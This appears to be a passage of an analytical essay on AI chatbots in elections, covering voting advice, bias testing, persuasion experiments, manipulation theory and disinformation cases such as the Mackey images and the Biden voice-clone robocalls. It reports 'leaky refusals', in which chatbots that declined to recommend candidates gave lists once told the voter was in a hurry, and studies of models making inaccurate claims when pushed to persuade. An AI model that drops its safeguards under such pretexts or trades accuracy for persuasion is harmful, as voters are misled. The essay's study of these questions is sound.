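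All five chatbots declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. Grok went from "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for" to "Here's a simple, quick list" in the next reply. Tim Chambers of the Dewey Square Group, who reviewed the transcripts, said his research team calls these "leaky refusals". None gave a list to the independent, who arguably needed help the most, since a New Yorker who votes on abortion or guns can usually choose by party label.

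OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were framed as responses to the voter's own criteria, and that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve such answers. It also said that requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of late September, though that week was more than a month before polling day.

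Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time". He is right that a rule has little value if a voter can get around it by saying she is busy. But the initial refusal might be the mistake. If a company thinks it is acceptable to match candidates to a voter's criteria, its chatbot should offer to do so in its first reply, to the independent voter as well as the others.

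NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes the case of Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who usually votes Republican but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT, which had once brushed off his political questions, told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. On immigration, it set out the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. Her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT said it had therefore avoided assuming that she held standard Democratic positions.

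Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot giving this kind of help may pick out material that confirms the way a voter already leans, leaving her more confident without having learned much. Johnson himself called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

### What public authorities have said

The strongest evidence against AI voting advice comes from the Netherlands. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that compare voters' views with the parties' positions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first,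 even when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly.

This is more a failure of accuracy than of neutrality. A voter who described the Christian Democratic programme and was told to vote for another party got a wrong answer. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) adds that the authority found a similar problem before the municipal elections of March 2026, when chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. The models had less information about the local parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes Danish research in which ChatGPT and Gemini also tended to favour certain parties.

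Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the companies to prevent people from using chatbots for voting advice. It approves of the older tools because, in its view, they only show which parties are closest to the voter, based on positions that anyone can check, and don't give advice. ChatGPT was trying to do much the same for Johnson, but without a checked set of positions. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of Dutch respondents aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

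The Dutch government could not enforce the authority's request. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026) discusses voting guides that people had built on language models for the municipal elections, one of which recommended parties that weren't standing. Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against such guides. Governments had always stayed out of voting tools to remain neutral, and he was considering whether that should change. He noted that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter duties, but the Dutch law for enforcing it was still being drafted. One of the guides, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline.

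Brazil went much further in March 2026, when its electoral court adopted new rules for providers of AI tools. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, the rules forbid providers to rank or recommend candidates, express opinions about them or show an electoral preference, even when a user asks. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?" a month later.

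The case for banning chatbots from giving voting advice is that bad recommendations can mislead many voters in the same direction without any of them seeing the pattern. Erikson replies that a ban would also remove something useful, because conventional voting tools mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot can start from whatever a voter knows and cares about. She prefers independent audits of the advice and clear labels on political advertising. She takes the risks seriously, including the evidence from experiments in which chatbots told to promote a party changed some people's voting plans.

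Erikson has the better argument for countries where chatbots have reliable data about the candidates. The Dutch results show how badly the advice can go wrong without such data. But Brazil's ban on ranking seems to cover even a table that orders candidates by how closely they match the voter's answers, roughly as StemWijzer has done for years.

### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers treat refusals differently in tests for political bias than in tests of safeguards. To test for bias, they usually give a model two requests that differ only in their politics, such as requests for a flyer against a Republican president and one against a Democratic president, and compare the replies. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. It measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses.

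Refusals need a grade of their own because equal treatment is easy to achieve by helping nobody:

| What the model does with the two flyers | Treats both sides equally? | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Writes both well | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Refuses both | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Writes one and refuses the other | No | 1 of 2 |
| Writes one well and the other half-heartedly | No | 0 of 2 |

Writing a weaker flyer for one side than for the other may be the most common form of bias in a model that rarely refuses. Refusal rates don't measure this, so someone has to read the flyers to find it.

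OpenAI's method from October 2025 counts five kinds of bias, including unjustified refusals of political requests and stating political opinions as the model's own. Critics can fairly object that declining to take sides is not bias. A doctor who won't tell patients how she votes isn't favouring anyone, and a chatbot that won't name the better candidate may be doing what a neutral adviser should.

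The objection is sound for opinions and voting advice, provided that the model declines for everyone. The Oversight Board's 41% is therefore not evidence of bias, since the models withheld opinions equally often for both groups of countries. The objection doesn't hold for the flyer, because helping both sides is as neutral as refusing both and far more useful. It also fails when refusals are uneven, as they were for critics of Xi Jinping and critics of King Charles.

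The results also depend on which pairs the developer chooses. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats identically and still refuse to criticise the Thai king, which a test built on American politics would not detect. The Dutch chatbots' bias is harder to detect because they sent voters to one party on the right and one on the left. A measure of average slant could rate them as balanced even though they steered centrist voters away from the parties closest to those voters' views.

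## Persuasion and campaigning: when influence becomes harmful

Candidates give speeches (E) and send texts (F) to win votes. If trying to change people's votes were harmful in itself, both requests would be harmful, and so would nearly everything else campaigns do. Success doesn't make persuasion harmful either, since good speechwriters win more votes than bad ones and nobody objects to their skill. The blanket label that *Safety for Whom?* puts on persuasion is therefore not enough to justify refusing a request. The justification has to be something wrong with the persuasion other than its purpose or success.

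### What campaigns use AI for

Campaigns mostly use AI for drafting, brainstorming and research, according to a survey of 200 current and former members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2025). Eighty-six per cent had tried AI for campaign work, and 59% used it at least weekly. About half thought AI had played a significant or moderate role in the 2024 elections, but only 9% called its role very significant.

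For *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 people in the industry, including consultants and sellers of AI tools, between October and December 2024. They found that most misuse of AI in the 2024 US election did not come from campaigns, but a few campaigns had AI talk to voters directly. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered chatbots that imitated them. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, though Kennedy's came back after his campaign switched to another company's model. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller. All four candidates lost, but their experiments got wide news coverage.

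Some uses involve no message to voters. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) mentions data analysis and debate preparation. Jackson and Martin (2024), in *Forget Deepfakes*, suggest that AI's greatest effect on politics may come from its ability to listen to voters.

Campaign practice may be moving towards uses of AI like the 500 texts. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which published Jackson and Harper's study, thinks AI companies' policies helped prevent misuse in 2024 but warns that those norms are breaking down. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that AI-made advertisements have become common in hard-fought Senate races and that candidates use AI for personalised outreach to voters.

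### Four accounts of manipulation

Many people would say that a campaign does wrong when it manipulates voters instead of persuading them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about where it begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews the main accounts and finds serious problems with all of them, but four of the accounts are useful for judging the speech and the texts.

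On one account, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Neither the speech nor the texts do this, because both give voters something to think about. But Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that this account misses a great deal of manipulation. He imagines a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The trick works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he is like them.

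Defenders of the account can answer that such a candidate subverts the voters' reason even if he doesn't bypass it. Gorin replies with the example of a second candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming and knows she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts which policies are popular, adopts those policies and argues for them persuasively. If the popular policies are also the right ones, her voters have good reasons to support her and reason well. Gorin thinks she has still manipulated them, because she chose her platform only for its effect on voters.

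If Gorin is right, a speech can be manipulative even though every sentence is true and every argument is sound, and the model that writes it has no way to detect the manipulation. But his verdict on Green seems too harsh. Voters usually want politicians to adopt popular policies, though they could fairly complain that Green hid how much her climate policy mattered to her, and a candidate can do that without a model's help.

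Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 definition the encyclopedia quotes, thought that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. Appealing to strong emotion does not always fit this definition. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts just before a nuclear explosion and a voice hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Many people consider it manipulative. But Noggle notes that Churchill's wartime speeches also stirred emotion, and few people would call them manipulative. A model therefore can't classify a frightening speech as manipulative without assessing whether the fear is reasonable.

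Rudinow's account gives clearer results for the 500 texts, because it depends on how the campaign divides up the voters. A pensioner's interest in pensions is not a weakness, but a text for people whom a marketing list describes as lonely or deep in debt probably does play on one. A user who wants different texts for different groups normally has to name the groups, so the model can often distinguish these cases.

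The third account, from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A public speech is about as open as influence can be, but the texts are less open. A voter who gets one knows that the campaign wants her vote, but she may not know that it used a file about her to choose her message, or that her neighbour got a different one. A related paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities in people's decision-making. Under that definition, the text about pensions would be acceptable even if the voter never learned why she got it.

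Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes open. In one of his examples, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. A campaign that tells supporters they will have betrayed their families if they don't donate by midnight is just as open, and disclosing how it chose the recipients would not make the message much better.

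Klenk views manipulation as careless influence. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks a manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows people any reasons to do what he wants. Claudia Mills, quoted by Gorin, similarly says that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". By this standard, a speech is fine if someone honestly tried to find out whether its arguments hold. The 500 texts are manipulative if the campaign tests thousands of versions and keeps whichever work, without checking whether they are true.

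Awkwardly, this account implies that two campaigns could send the same text and only one would be manipulating anyone. Another difficulty, which Noggle raises, is whose attitude counts when dozens of people make an advertisement together. A language model adds one more contributor. Still, carelessness is the fault developers can do most about, because they can train a model to check the claims it writes instead of choosing them for their effect, even though they can't make a campaign care about the truth.

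Under a stricter standard, speakers would use only the reasons that convinced them. According to Noggle, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes this as one of several conditions that together guarantee that an attempt at persuasion is not manipulative. A trade union that backs a candidate because of her wage policy, but tells commuters about her railway plans, would not meet this condition. Most professional speechwriters wouldn't either. But Dowding offers the conditions as a guarantee, not a definition, so failing to meet one doesn't prove manipulation and would be a poor reason for a model to refuse.

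### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion support the worry about carelessness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults online and had them talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements of that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

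The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference:

| What the researchers changed | Change in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | +3.50 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | +2.32 |
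| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |

Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use. Telling the model to use techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour, either appealing to the participant's moral values or "deep canvassing" (a method from doorstep campaigning), was less effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

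Most philosophers would call giving people facts and evidence rational persuasion, which is reassuring, but the claims were often inaccurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims more accurate than not. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation would then contain about 22 claims, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

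The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of good claims when it has to produce many. So a campaign that insists on accuracy may not lose much persuasiveness, though it may have to make fewer claims.

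### Comparisons with campaign advertising

A persuasive chatbot is more worrying if it persuades better than the methods campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this in August 2025 with 12,988 Americans. Some talked to a chatbot that argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or against a $15 minimum wage. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the tuition policy. A placebo group watched something unrelated or saw a blank page.

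On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points over the placebo group, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. Because of a survey fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the minimum-wage video, so Chen and colleagues estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment for differences between the two groups of participants. The tuition comparison is more trustworthy because everyone took part in the same experiment.

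Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of the four models on both issues, and Grok 4 was the weakest on tuition. A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models, again put Claude first and Grok last. This time each chatbot argued against whatever the participant believed. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same instruction to rely on information. In August, the instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Dense factual argument may therefore be a good strategy for only some models.

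The chatbots in the August experiment never refused to persuade, but each was only making a case that politicians make every day.

### Why a change of opinion is not a vote

Both teams measured opinions about policies, and a voter can change her mind about the minimum wage without changing which party she supports. Lin and colleagues (2025) studied voting more directly by testing how 12 models affected candidate preferences in three elections, although people may not vote for the candidate they say they prefer. Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier experiments on political advertisements, but Chen and colleagues consider such comparisons weak because the participants and settings differed.

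The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect is quite durable for one nine-minute conversation, but a campaign that held its conversations in September would lose much of the benefit before November.

A bigger obstacle is getting people to take part. Participants in these studies were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up a demanding political conversation without payment. In an invented example, a chatbot wins over 20 of every 100 people who talk to it, but only 1 voter in 100 talks to it, so it gains 2 votes per 1,000 voters. An advertisement that wins over 1 viewer in 100 and reaches half the electorate gains 5. Chen and colleagues' comparison with video does not account for reach, because it measures the effect on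 people who saw the message. A short video can reach people who would never open a chat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have exaggerated AI's effect on elections, and one of its reasons is the difficulty of reaching the intended audience.

The speech and the texts are one-way messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, which implies that the messages moved readers by about seven points. That is still a considerable effect, but these readers had agreed to read 200 words of political argument, and most people who get a campaign text have not.

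### Scale

A large number of messages is one possible sign of harm. The Brennan Center's *Generative AI Political Advertising* says delivering the right message to the right person used to take a lot of labour and expertise. A model now does most of that labour, so a dishonest campaign can tell many more lies for the same money. OpenAI bans producing campaign messages at scale altogether.

But campaigns have long operated at scale. A party that mails the same leaflet to ten million homes reaches far more people than one that sends 500 different messages to a small town, and few people object to the leaflet because of how many copies were sent.

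Defenders of the marker can reply that the problem is variety rather than reach. Journalists and opponents can read one leaflet and answer it in public, but they may never see most of the 500 texts. A candidate could promise pensioners more spending and business owners lower taxes without either group noticing the conflict. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify refusing. Although scale makes other faults worse, 500 honest and consistent texts are no more harmful than one. The campaign could publish all 500, and a model that writes them in one session is unusually well placed to detect conflicting promises.

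### Targeting by personal traits

The evidence so far suggests that targeting adds little to a model's persuasiveness, despite the fear that a model could use what a campaign knows about each voter to find the argument she is least able to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversation, two of which used the participant's age, gender, party and other details as well as her opinions. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point.

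That result may not apply to the 500 texts. People reveal things about themselves in a conversation, so a chatbot can adapt to them even if it wasn't given their details. The sender of a text message can't adapt this way, so advance information about the recipient might matter more. An average could also hide large effects on a few vulnerable people.

Ordinary campaigning is again a counterexample. The Brennan Center calls microtargeting, or sending different messages to narrow groups of voters, part of the bedrock of modern campaigns. Even a volunteer with no data will talk about schools when a woman with three children answers the door. Many voters would find a campaign less useful, and no more respectful, if it ignored their circumstances.

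One answer is that the volunteer uses what anyone could see, while a campaign may rely on data that the voter never knowingly gave it. This privacy complaint is serious, but it applies equally to a text that a human copywriter wrote from the same data. Rudinow's account offers a more useful distinction for a model. A text to farmers about farm subsidies gives them a relevant fact, while a text that uses someone's recent bereavement to frighten her about hospital closures takes advantage of her, and a model could reasonably decline to write it.

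### Undisclosed AI authorship

AAPC reports that disclosure consistently makes political consultants more accepting of borderline practices, and that 90% consider it unethical to alter the context of a video without saying so. The argument for requiring disclosure is that voters can't judge a message properly unless they know where it came from.

Candidates have long read speeches that somebody else wrote, usually without mentioning it. Audiences don't feel deceived, because the candidate is responsible for the words no matter who wrote them. There seems to be little reason for this to change when a model writes the draft. A rule requiring disclosure whenever a model helps with a draft would also cover a candidate who asked a chatbot to shorten two paragraphs.

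Supporters of disclosure have a much better case when AI holds the conversation. Someone who spends ten minutes on the phone with a person she thinks is a volunteer may be moved partly because a fellow citizen gave up an evening to call her. If the caller is software, she has drawn a false conclusion about how much support the candidate has. A campaign caller built on a language model should therefore say that it is AI. The speech and the texts don't need such a label as long as they come openly from the campaign, though a message from an invented voter would be different.

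### Inaccuracy

Accuracy is the most promising of the five markers. A false claim about an opponent's voting record misleads people whether it appears in one speech or 500 texts, and whether a person or a model wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give reason to expect false claims from models, which tend to make more of them when pushed to be more persuasive.

Applied strictly, though, the marker would rule out a lot of normal politics. Candidates call their opponents' budgets disastrous and promise the best schools in the country. Nobody can check such statements, and listeners know not to take them literally. Accurate statements can mislead too. Gorin describes a doctor who wants to discourage a patient from having a treatment, so he truthfully tells her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. Noggle discusses a similar political tactic, in which a team releases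 a huge amount of information and then offers the confused public a biased interpretation of it. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes could have much the same effect even if all 25 are true.

The reply is to limit the marker to checkable claims, such as a vote, a date or an unemployment figure. This excludes rhetoric and misses some misleading speeches, but it covers the kind of claim that the experiments counted. A model with a search tool can check many of those claims before writing them. If a user asks for a speech with a false statistic, the model can use the correct figure and explain the change. This helps an honest campaign more than a refusal would, and it still denies a dishonest campaign the false statistic.

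### Unequal access

If only one side has the most persuasive models, it gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its ideas. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about powerful organisations with exclusive access to the best training methods. Their results partly support this concern, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

Campaigns are already unequal in this way, however. Wealthy ones hire better speechwriters and buy more advertising, and a speech doesn't become manipulative just because the other candidate couldn't afford one as good. Countries that try to reduce this inequality usually limit spending or fund parties publicly.

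AI might even reduce the gap between rich and poor campaigns. The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* describes the hope that AI will help campaigns that can't afford consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by adding a second model to choose its replies. This helps poor campaigns, but it also helps anyone who wants to avoid a large company's safeguards. Refusing to write speeches would make access to help less equal, because it would affect a first-time school board candidate much more than a senator with a staff of writers.

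### A hard case: persuading people of the truth

These doubts about AI persuasion are harder to apply when the aim is to correct a falsehood. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 registered American voters in the last days before the 2024 election. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they encounter it in full. The Caltech-led study used GPT-4o to write the warnings. About nine in ten participants talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an article.

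Half the topics concerned claims that noncitizens were voting in large numbers, and half concerned dead or impossibly old people on the electoral rolls. A control group got material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

Agreement was 0.32 points lower among people who had received a warning than in the control group. About a week later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20. The initial difference would be about 3 points on a 100-point scale, well below the average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Linegar and colleagues think the effect was smaller partly because they limited the chatbot to factual material about elections. They found no clear sign that the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours more than the much cheaper article did.

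The methods were similar to those that worry people when campaigns use them. The researchers had refined the instructions for the articles to make them more persuasive. The chatbot followed a script in which it raised each rumour, presented facts against it and asked for the participant's reaction. It could answer questions, but the researchers had chosen the conclusion in advance. If dense factual argument or a fixed aim were enough to make persuasion harmful, this study would have been harmful.

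Few people would accept that, because the rumours were false and the facts came largely from a government agency responsible for election security. But the researchers also wanted to increase confidence in the election, which is a different aim from correcting a rumour. Whether people ought to have confidence depends on how well officials run the election. The warnings initially raised confidence by 0.16 points, with the largest increase among Republicans, who had the least confidence to begin with. After the election the warnings had no clear effect, probably because learning who had won changed people's confidence far more than any warning could.

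The warnings also reduced belief in rumours on the topic they hadn't covered, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could also mean that people became more suspicious of any report of election problems, including true ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all its rumours were false. However, the researchers cite a recent review of other studies in which such warnings made people better at telling reliable information from unreliable.

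A government that had rigged an election could use the same script to warn its citizens against accurate reports of fraud. It could copy the friendly tone, the questions and the steady supply of factual claims, but the claims would have to be false. A model asked to write those warnings would get more useful information by checking the claims against independent reports than by examining the technique.

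## Disinformation, satire and invented speakers

A fact-check would catch the text saying that the vote has moved to Wednesday (H), but it might miss the letter from the retired nurse (G). Many people would call both disinformation, although the lie in the first is about the election and the lie in the second is about who is speaking.

### What philosophers mean by disinformation

Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. He reaches this definition by finding counterexamples to simpler ones. The philosopher Luciano Floridi once proposed that disinformation is false content whose source knows it is false. That definition would also cover jokes and satire, such as the Onion's report that Al Gore had put his infant son in a rocket to escape a dying planet.

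Another philosopher, James Fetzer, compared disinformation to lying. Lying requires an intention to mislead, so his account leaves out jokes. Fallis objects that it also leaves out pictures, which include some of the clearest examples of disinformation. In 2004, for instance, people circulated a picture, made by combining two photographs, that showed John Kerry and Jane Fonda on stage together at a rally against the Vietnam War.

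Fallis also thinks that disinformation can be true, since a true statement can be misleading. He uses the word "function" to cover cases in which nobody plans to deceive, as long as the source benefits when people are misled. A website that keeps running false election stories because believers click on them could qualify, even if its owner never thinks about whether they are true. An honest mistake doesn't qualify, so the Chicago Tribune's 1948 headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was not disinformation.

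Critics of this approach doubt that disinformation is a kind of information. Hayward (2021) suggests in *Conceptualizing Disinformation* that the term can instead refer to a function or an effect. If so, reading a single text may not be enough to tell whether it is disinformation, because the same words can have different effects in different places.

Some philosophers go further and define disinformation as any content that tends to make people more ignorant, whatever its source intended. For example, a trusted local journalist who is too easily impressed by a few dissenting scientists might keep reporting that experts disagree about vaccines. Each report is true and she means no harm, but her viewers end up knowing less. By this standard, she is spreading disinformation, and so is a chatbot that confidently gives last year's registration deadline. But accurate information can also backfire,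 so a correct statement about mail ballots might count as disinformation if it made suspicious readers more suspicious.

A model cannot apply any of these definitions to a request as a rule, because definitions based on intention or function depend on facts about the user, and those based on effects depend on an audience the model cannot observe. Splitting the concept into separate questions and checking which ones a model can answer is more useful.

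### Four tests

1. Is the content false or misleading?
2. Does anyone intend to deceive?
3. Does the content misrepresent who is speaking?
4. Does it interfere with voting, by deceiving or frightening people out of casting a valid vote?

A yes counts against a request. The table applies the tests to the Wednesday text, the nurse's letter and three other kinds of political content:

| Content | False or misleading? | Intent to deceive? | Speaker misrepresented? | Interferes with voting? |
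|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text saying that the vote has moved to Wednesday (H) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it poses as an official notice | Yes |
| Letter from an invented nurse (G) | At least about the nurse | Usually | Yes | No |
| True but selective attack advertisement | Often | Sometimes | No | No |
| Disputed allegation of fraud | Not yet known | Often not | No | Not directly |
| Obvious joke | False but not misleading | No | No | No |

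The Wednesday text fails every test when someone sends it to voters as a trick. Few people would believe such a message from a stranger, so it nearly always has to appear to come from an election office. This kind of trick is older than chatbots. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), robocalls on the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary told people that voting would take place the next day.

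The nurse's letter is harder to judge because thousands of real nurses may hold the opinion in it. But the letter gives readers false evidence about its author. They trust her because she says she worked in hospitals and changed her mind, and neither happened. This goes further than a pen name, which only withholds evidence about the author. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers as "Publius", and in 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The campaign could publish the same arguments under its own name and lose only the undeserved credibility that the invented nurse gave them.

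Suppose a councillor voted against a school budget in March and for a larger one in June, and her opponent's attack advertisement mentions only the March vote. Fallis's definition would count the advertisement as disinformation if its function is to make voters think she opposes school funding. But a model that refused to write it would have to refuse a lot of campaign material, because most attack advertisements leave out something in the target's favour. The councillor can also respond by publicising her June vote.

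The disputed allegation might be that the county counted dead people's ballots, and a user might ask for a post saying so while a court is still hearing the case. She may be sincere. If the court later confirms the allegation, a model that refused to help will have suppressed a true report of fraud. A model could reasonably add that the case is still open, which makes the post more accurate and still lets her make the allegation. Once the court has rejected the allegation on the evidence, the first test gives a much firmer answer.

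The Onion's story about Gore is false but misleads hardly anyone. Other jokes are harder to classify, such as the old one that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. Friends who know the election date will take it as a joke, but a first-time voter who gets it as an unsigned text might believe it.

Most of the tests would be too broad if a model applied them alone. A ban on false content would block satire, and fiction would be impossible without invented speakers. The test for interference with voting comes closest to being sufficient, but only because it requires deception or intimidation. Without that requirement, it would also cover sincere calls to boycott an election, which keep people from voting but are ordinary advocacy.

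### What a model can observe

A model can check a voting date, and it can often detect a request to invent a speaker because the user asks for a made-up name and career. But it can't determine what the user intends or where the text will go.

A novelist writing about a stolen election might want a hoax text for a chapter, a teacher might want one for a lesson on spotting hoaxes, and a propagandist might want one to send to voters. All three could type the same request. Asking what the text is for would give a model only weak evidence, because the propagandist can easily claim to be a novelist.

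The details each user needs are better evidence of their purpose. A novelist can set her hoax in an invented town, and a teacher can accept an example with a warning in the middle of the message. Neither is likely to need a real county's name, next week's date and the real election office's telephone number. The model can therefore offer a version that works for both of them, although a propagandist could put the real details back in within a minute.

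This works less well for the nurse's letter. A realistic letter for a novel would read much like one for a newspaper, and it may contain no details that the model could safely change. A labelled example would suit the teacher, but anyone could delete the label.

### Mackey and the vote-by-text images

US criminal cases show how hard it is to prove intent, even for investigators with far more evidence than a model has. In 2016 Douglass Mackey ran a popular pro-Trump Twitter account under the name Ricky Vaughn. A week before the presidential election, he posted images that looked like advertisements for Hillary Clinton and told her supporters to vote by texting her first name to a number, which is not a valid way to vote.

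A jury convicted Mackey in 2023 of conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. The Second Circuit reversed the conviction in July 2025 (*United States v. Mackey*) and ordered the lower court to acquit him. The law applies only when two or more people conspire, and both sides agreed that Mackey would not have broken it by posting the images on his own. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he had knowingly joined a plan.

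Prosecutors relied on a private message group called the War Room, whose members had discussed similar images. The group received more than 600 messages a day, but only 12 of the messages in evidence concerned the scheme, and prosecutors could not show that Mackey had read them. He said he found the images on 4chan, a public message board. The Second Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that the law applied to such a scheme, so it did not decide whether lying to people about how to vote is a crime under that law. People who cite the ruling as protection for such lies are reading too much into it.

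Mackey testified at the trial that he wanted to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign, and that anyone would know you can't vote from home. A War Room member known as Microchip, who pleaded guilty, testified that he had hoped Clinton's supporters would see his posts and vote incorrectly. A model asked for such an image wouldn't know the user's motive, but it could establish that the voting method doesn't exist and that the advertisement pretends to come from Clinton's campaign, which is enough to justify refusing.

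### The New Hampshire robocalls

Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them to "save your vote" for the November general election. The Brennan Center describes this as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter people from voting in a US election. Making the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes.

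The calls clearly meet three of the tests. Biden had not recorded the message, voting in a primary doesn't stop someone from voting in November, and the calls told people to skip the primary. Intent was disputed. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

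A model should clearly refuse a request for calls like Kramer's, even though a jury acquitted him. A jury has to be sure of guilt before it convicts, but a model can refuse with less certainty, because an honest user loses very little if it won't produce a president's voice telling his supporters to stay home. Kramer could have warned people about AI with a recording that told listeners it was fake.

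### Laws against false campaign speech

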